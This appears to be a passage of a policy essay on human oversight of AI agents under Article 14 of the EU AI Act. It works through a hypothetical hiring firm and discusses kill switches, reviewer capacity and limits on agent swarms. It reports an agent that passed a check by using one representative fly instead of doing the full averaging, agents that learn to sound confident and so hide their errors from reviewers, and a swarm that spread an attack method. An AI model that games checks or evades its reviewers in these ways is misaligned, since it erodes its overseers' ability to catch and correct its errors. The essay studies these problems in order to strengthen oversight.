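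There is little official guidance on agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says that existing rules cover agents without making them a separate category, but calls the Commission's thinking "only preliminary". Under its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an agent can count as high-risk if its provider markets it for all kinds of work and doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses. An employer that turns a general-purpose agent into a hiring tool may take on the provider's duties. The law firm Freshfields adds that a company can't avoid the rules by splitting a system into several agents, because the draft treats them as a whole.

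The guidelines are not binding, and they cover only classification. The Commission plans separate guidance on how to comply. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has already published its own guide to Article 14.

### Must a person review every decision?

Suppose a recruitment firm uses the twenty agents introduced earlier to screen job applications, which is a high-risk use. If the agents take 12 actions per applicant, such as opening the CV, checking qualifications and sending a reply, they process 1,200 applicants an hour.

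On a strict reading of Article 14, a person must review each decision before it takes effect. Point (d) refers to overriding the output "in any particular situation", and nobody can override a decision they haven't seen. Point (b) mentions recommendations for decisions "to be taken by natural persons", which suggests that a person still decides. The Brussels Times' *EU to regulate AI hiring, human oversight mandatory from 2026* (2026) similarly reports that an AI system may not make a final hiring decision without a qualified person involved, though it gives the old start date.

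The firm would then need 20 reviewers working at once if each applicant took a minute to review, or 100 if each took five. Both numbers are far below the 240 needed to approve every action, because the reviewers would judge only the result for each applicant. They could miss a fault in how the agents reached it.

Under a more flexible reading, automatic limits, monitoring and a stop mechanism can replace individual review. The first paragraph requires that people *can* oversee the system while it is in use, but does not require them to approve each output. The third ties oversight to the system's level of autonomy, so lawmakers evidently expected some systems to work with less supervision than others. Points (a) and (e) describe monitoring and stopping. The aai-institute's engineering guide *Human Oversight* uses dashboard warnings as an example and links almost all its recommended practices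 to monitoring.

The two-person rule also supports the flexible reading. It is the only part of Article 14 that forbids a deployer to act before someone has confirmed the output, which suggests that lawmakers did not want to require prior confirmation for every high-risk system. A defender of the strict reading could reply that the rule applies "in addition" to the rest of the article, so it merely adds a second reviewer to the one already required.

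The flexible reading fits the wording better, but a stop button alone would not satisfy it. The overseer must also be able to reverse an output, so the firm might hold each rejection for a day before sending it. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle which reading is correct. The EU's data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, so the firm may need human involvement in rejections whatever Article 14 means.

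Article 14's purpose supports the strict reading better than its text does. The article is meant to protect fundamental rights, which belong to individuals. If the agents wrongly reject 2% of applicants, that is 24 people an hour, and a control chart that treats 2% as normal will not raise an alarm. Monitoring can show that the system works well on average without helping any of those 24. But individual review helps them only if the reviewer notices the mistake, and Anthropic's paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

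Gardhouse and colleagues object that a kill switch has to be set for events someone has anticipated, while agents often work in unfamiliar situations. This is true of a switch triggered by a particular fault, but a cap on rejections per hour works whatever the cause. They also object that a rollback needs a safe state to return to, which is harder to answer. The firm can withdraw a rejection email, but the applicant may already have taken another job.

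If the overseer takes two minutes to notice a fault and press the button, the agents will have taken 480 more actions, affecting about 40 applicants. EU rules for trading firms require a kill function and alerts within five seconds, but Article 14 sets no time limits.

### Oversight that people can't perform

Ben Green, a technology policy researcher, criticised this kind of law before the EU passed the AI Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people can't provide the oversight these policies require. He concluded that the policies make matters worse because promising human oversight legitimises flawed systems that governments should have fixed or rejected.

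The low catch rates among people approving agents' actions support the first part of Green's argument. The second part is harder to test because it depends on what governments would have done without the promise of oversight. Article 14 partly addresses his argument. It describes oversight as a protection especially against risks that remain after the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, have been met, so a provider can't use a human overseer as an excuse to ignore those requirements.

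In *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh list four things an overseer needs: adequate knowledge of the system, sufficient observation of what it does, meaningful control over it, and the ability to intervene in time to matter. They argue that agent builders concentrate on intervention because adding a pause button is easier than giving a usable account of what the agent has done.

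Their evidence comes from a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Its answer was within the permitted margin of error, but the researchers reviewed its work and found that it had represented the whole group with one fly, whose speed happened to be close to the average.

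Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, could check the data quickly with a graph, because a walking fly's left and right legs should alternate. But one programming language the agents used counts from zero and another from one. If an agent didn't adjust for this, it could attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph would still look plausible.

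Passi and Singh studied a team that examines agents' work after it is finished, so their cases don't show how people perform under time pressure. They also don't show how often such faults occur. In the fly case, an expert with the records and enough time found the mistake. Time may be harder to supply than the expert or the records. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer one question about presidents' birthplaces. The log was 7,230 words long, which would take about half an hour to read at 250 words a minute.

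Article 14 already covers much of what Passi and Singh ask for, since it requires that overseers be able to understand, monitor, override and stop a system, but it doesn't guarantee them time to do so. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with suitable competence, training and authority, but it sets no minimum time per decision and no maximum number of agents per person.

Passi and Singh warn that an overseer without enough time or information becomes a *moral crumple zone*, a term coined by the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure that others caused, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. The overseer doesn't always take the blame. Regulators fined the firms after the Knight Capital and Citigroup failures, and the AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, which are usually companies. But a company can dismiss the employee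 who clicked "approve", and a freelancer who runs a team of agents is both deployer and overseer.

### Designing agents around the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents reduces the attention and skill that oversight requires. They want developers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. For example, an agent could ask reviewers to record their own view before showing its recommendation, so the recommendation doesn't sway them. It could also present related actions together instead of one at a time. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and have people regularly do the work without AI.

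Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, which they have not measured. If a company trains its agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents learn to sound confident. Their mistakes then become even harder for the next reviewers to see.

Their argument that people lose skills is plausible but unevenly supported. It relies partly on developers' accounts of their own boredom and on a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, a very different task from supervising agents. They didn't test their proposals together on people overseeing agents, and they acknowledge early evidence that users like systems less when the design discourages overreliance.

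Even if every proposal worked, careful review would take time. Suppose that recording an independent view first doubles the time per case from one minute to two. A reviewer who receives 28.8 escalated cases an hour would then be busy 96% of the time, up from 48%. By the queueing formula used earlier, the mean time to settle a case would rise from 1.9 minutes to 50. The firm would have to escalate fewer cases or hire more reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues propose automated checks and limits on what an agent may do without approval, which would reduce the number of cases.

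### Making the deployer responsible

The employer, rather than the reviewer, usually chooses how many agents to run and how many people share the reviewing. This is the best reason to make the employer responsible for whether oversight works. Green proposed a version of this for governments. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that its human oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve the plan. Passi and Singh want deployers to decide in advance who can halt an agent, cancel its passwords or contest its output, and to count this as part of those people's jobs.

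The AI Act moves only partly in this direction. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that providers must specify oversight measures, but that deployers have no clear duty to implement complex ones. The gap may be narrower than they suggest, because deployers must follow the provider's instructions, which must describe the oversight measures. Some deployers, mainly public bodies, must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, though a private recruitment firm would usually be exempt. The European Commission has drafted a questionnaire for this assessment, according to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

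An organisation can meet such duties on paper without improving anything. Knight Capital's chief executive signed the required certificate months before its router failed. One company may also supply the model, another build the agent and a third use it, and each can blame another when something goes wrong. The deployer may lack the information it needs. Gardhouse and colleagues find that model providers don't have to disclose enough for close oversight further down the chain.

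Regulators could demand test results instead of certificates. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. If a reviewer catches 15 out of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. Measuring it to within five percentage points takes about 290 planted errors. Reviewers may also become more careful if they know about the test. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use the data to monitor staff for other purposes.

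### Limiting the number or speed of agents

The business academic Tom Davenport (2026) argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents, because people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He mentions a rival proposal from Google DeepMind researchers, who rely on agents to monitor one another but admit that nobody has yet worked out how.

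The Hugging Face attack gives Davenport's proposal some support, because hundreds of agents copied a method that one had found, and nine agents could not have spread it so widely. But he offers no evidence for the figure of ten, and limiting the number of agents does little to limit their speed. Nine agents that each act every five seconds take 6,480 actions an hour, enough to occupy 108 reviewers who each check one action a minute. One reviewer could keep up only if each agent acted no more than once every nine minutes.

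A limit on the number of agents also treats harmless and dangerous work alike. It would have prevented OpenAI from using about 10,000 agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, although a computer can check the resulting proof, but would still allow a single agent with access to a customer database. Companies could get around the limit by giving each agent more work, and regulators would have to decide whether a helper that an agent runs for a few seconds counts as another agent.

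Others want to slow AI down at an earlier stage. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause in development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). A pause in development would not slow the agents that companies already use. In November two groups that advise the European Commission on science and ethics published a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism). According to DG Humana's summary, *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), the statement recommends matching the pace of development and deployment to the danger, with stronger oversight for uses that are highly autonomous or hard to reverse.

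A narrower speed limit would apply only to actions that nobody can undo. The recruitment firm could let its agents read and score applications at full speed but make them wait for a person to review any irreversible step. If one action in 480 is irreversible, a person would have to review 30 an hour, half of what one reviewer can handle at one minute per action. A provider could build such a limit into a system as an oversight measure under Article 14. But in hiring, the irreversible steps include most rejections, and at 1,200 applicants an hour the firm would again need about 20 reviewers or much slower agents.
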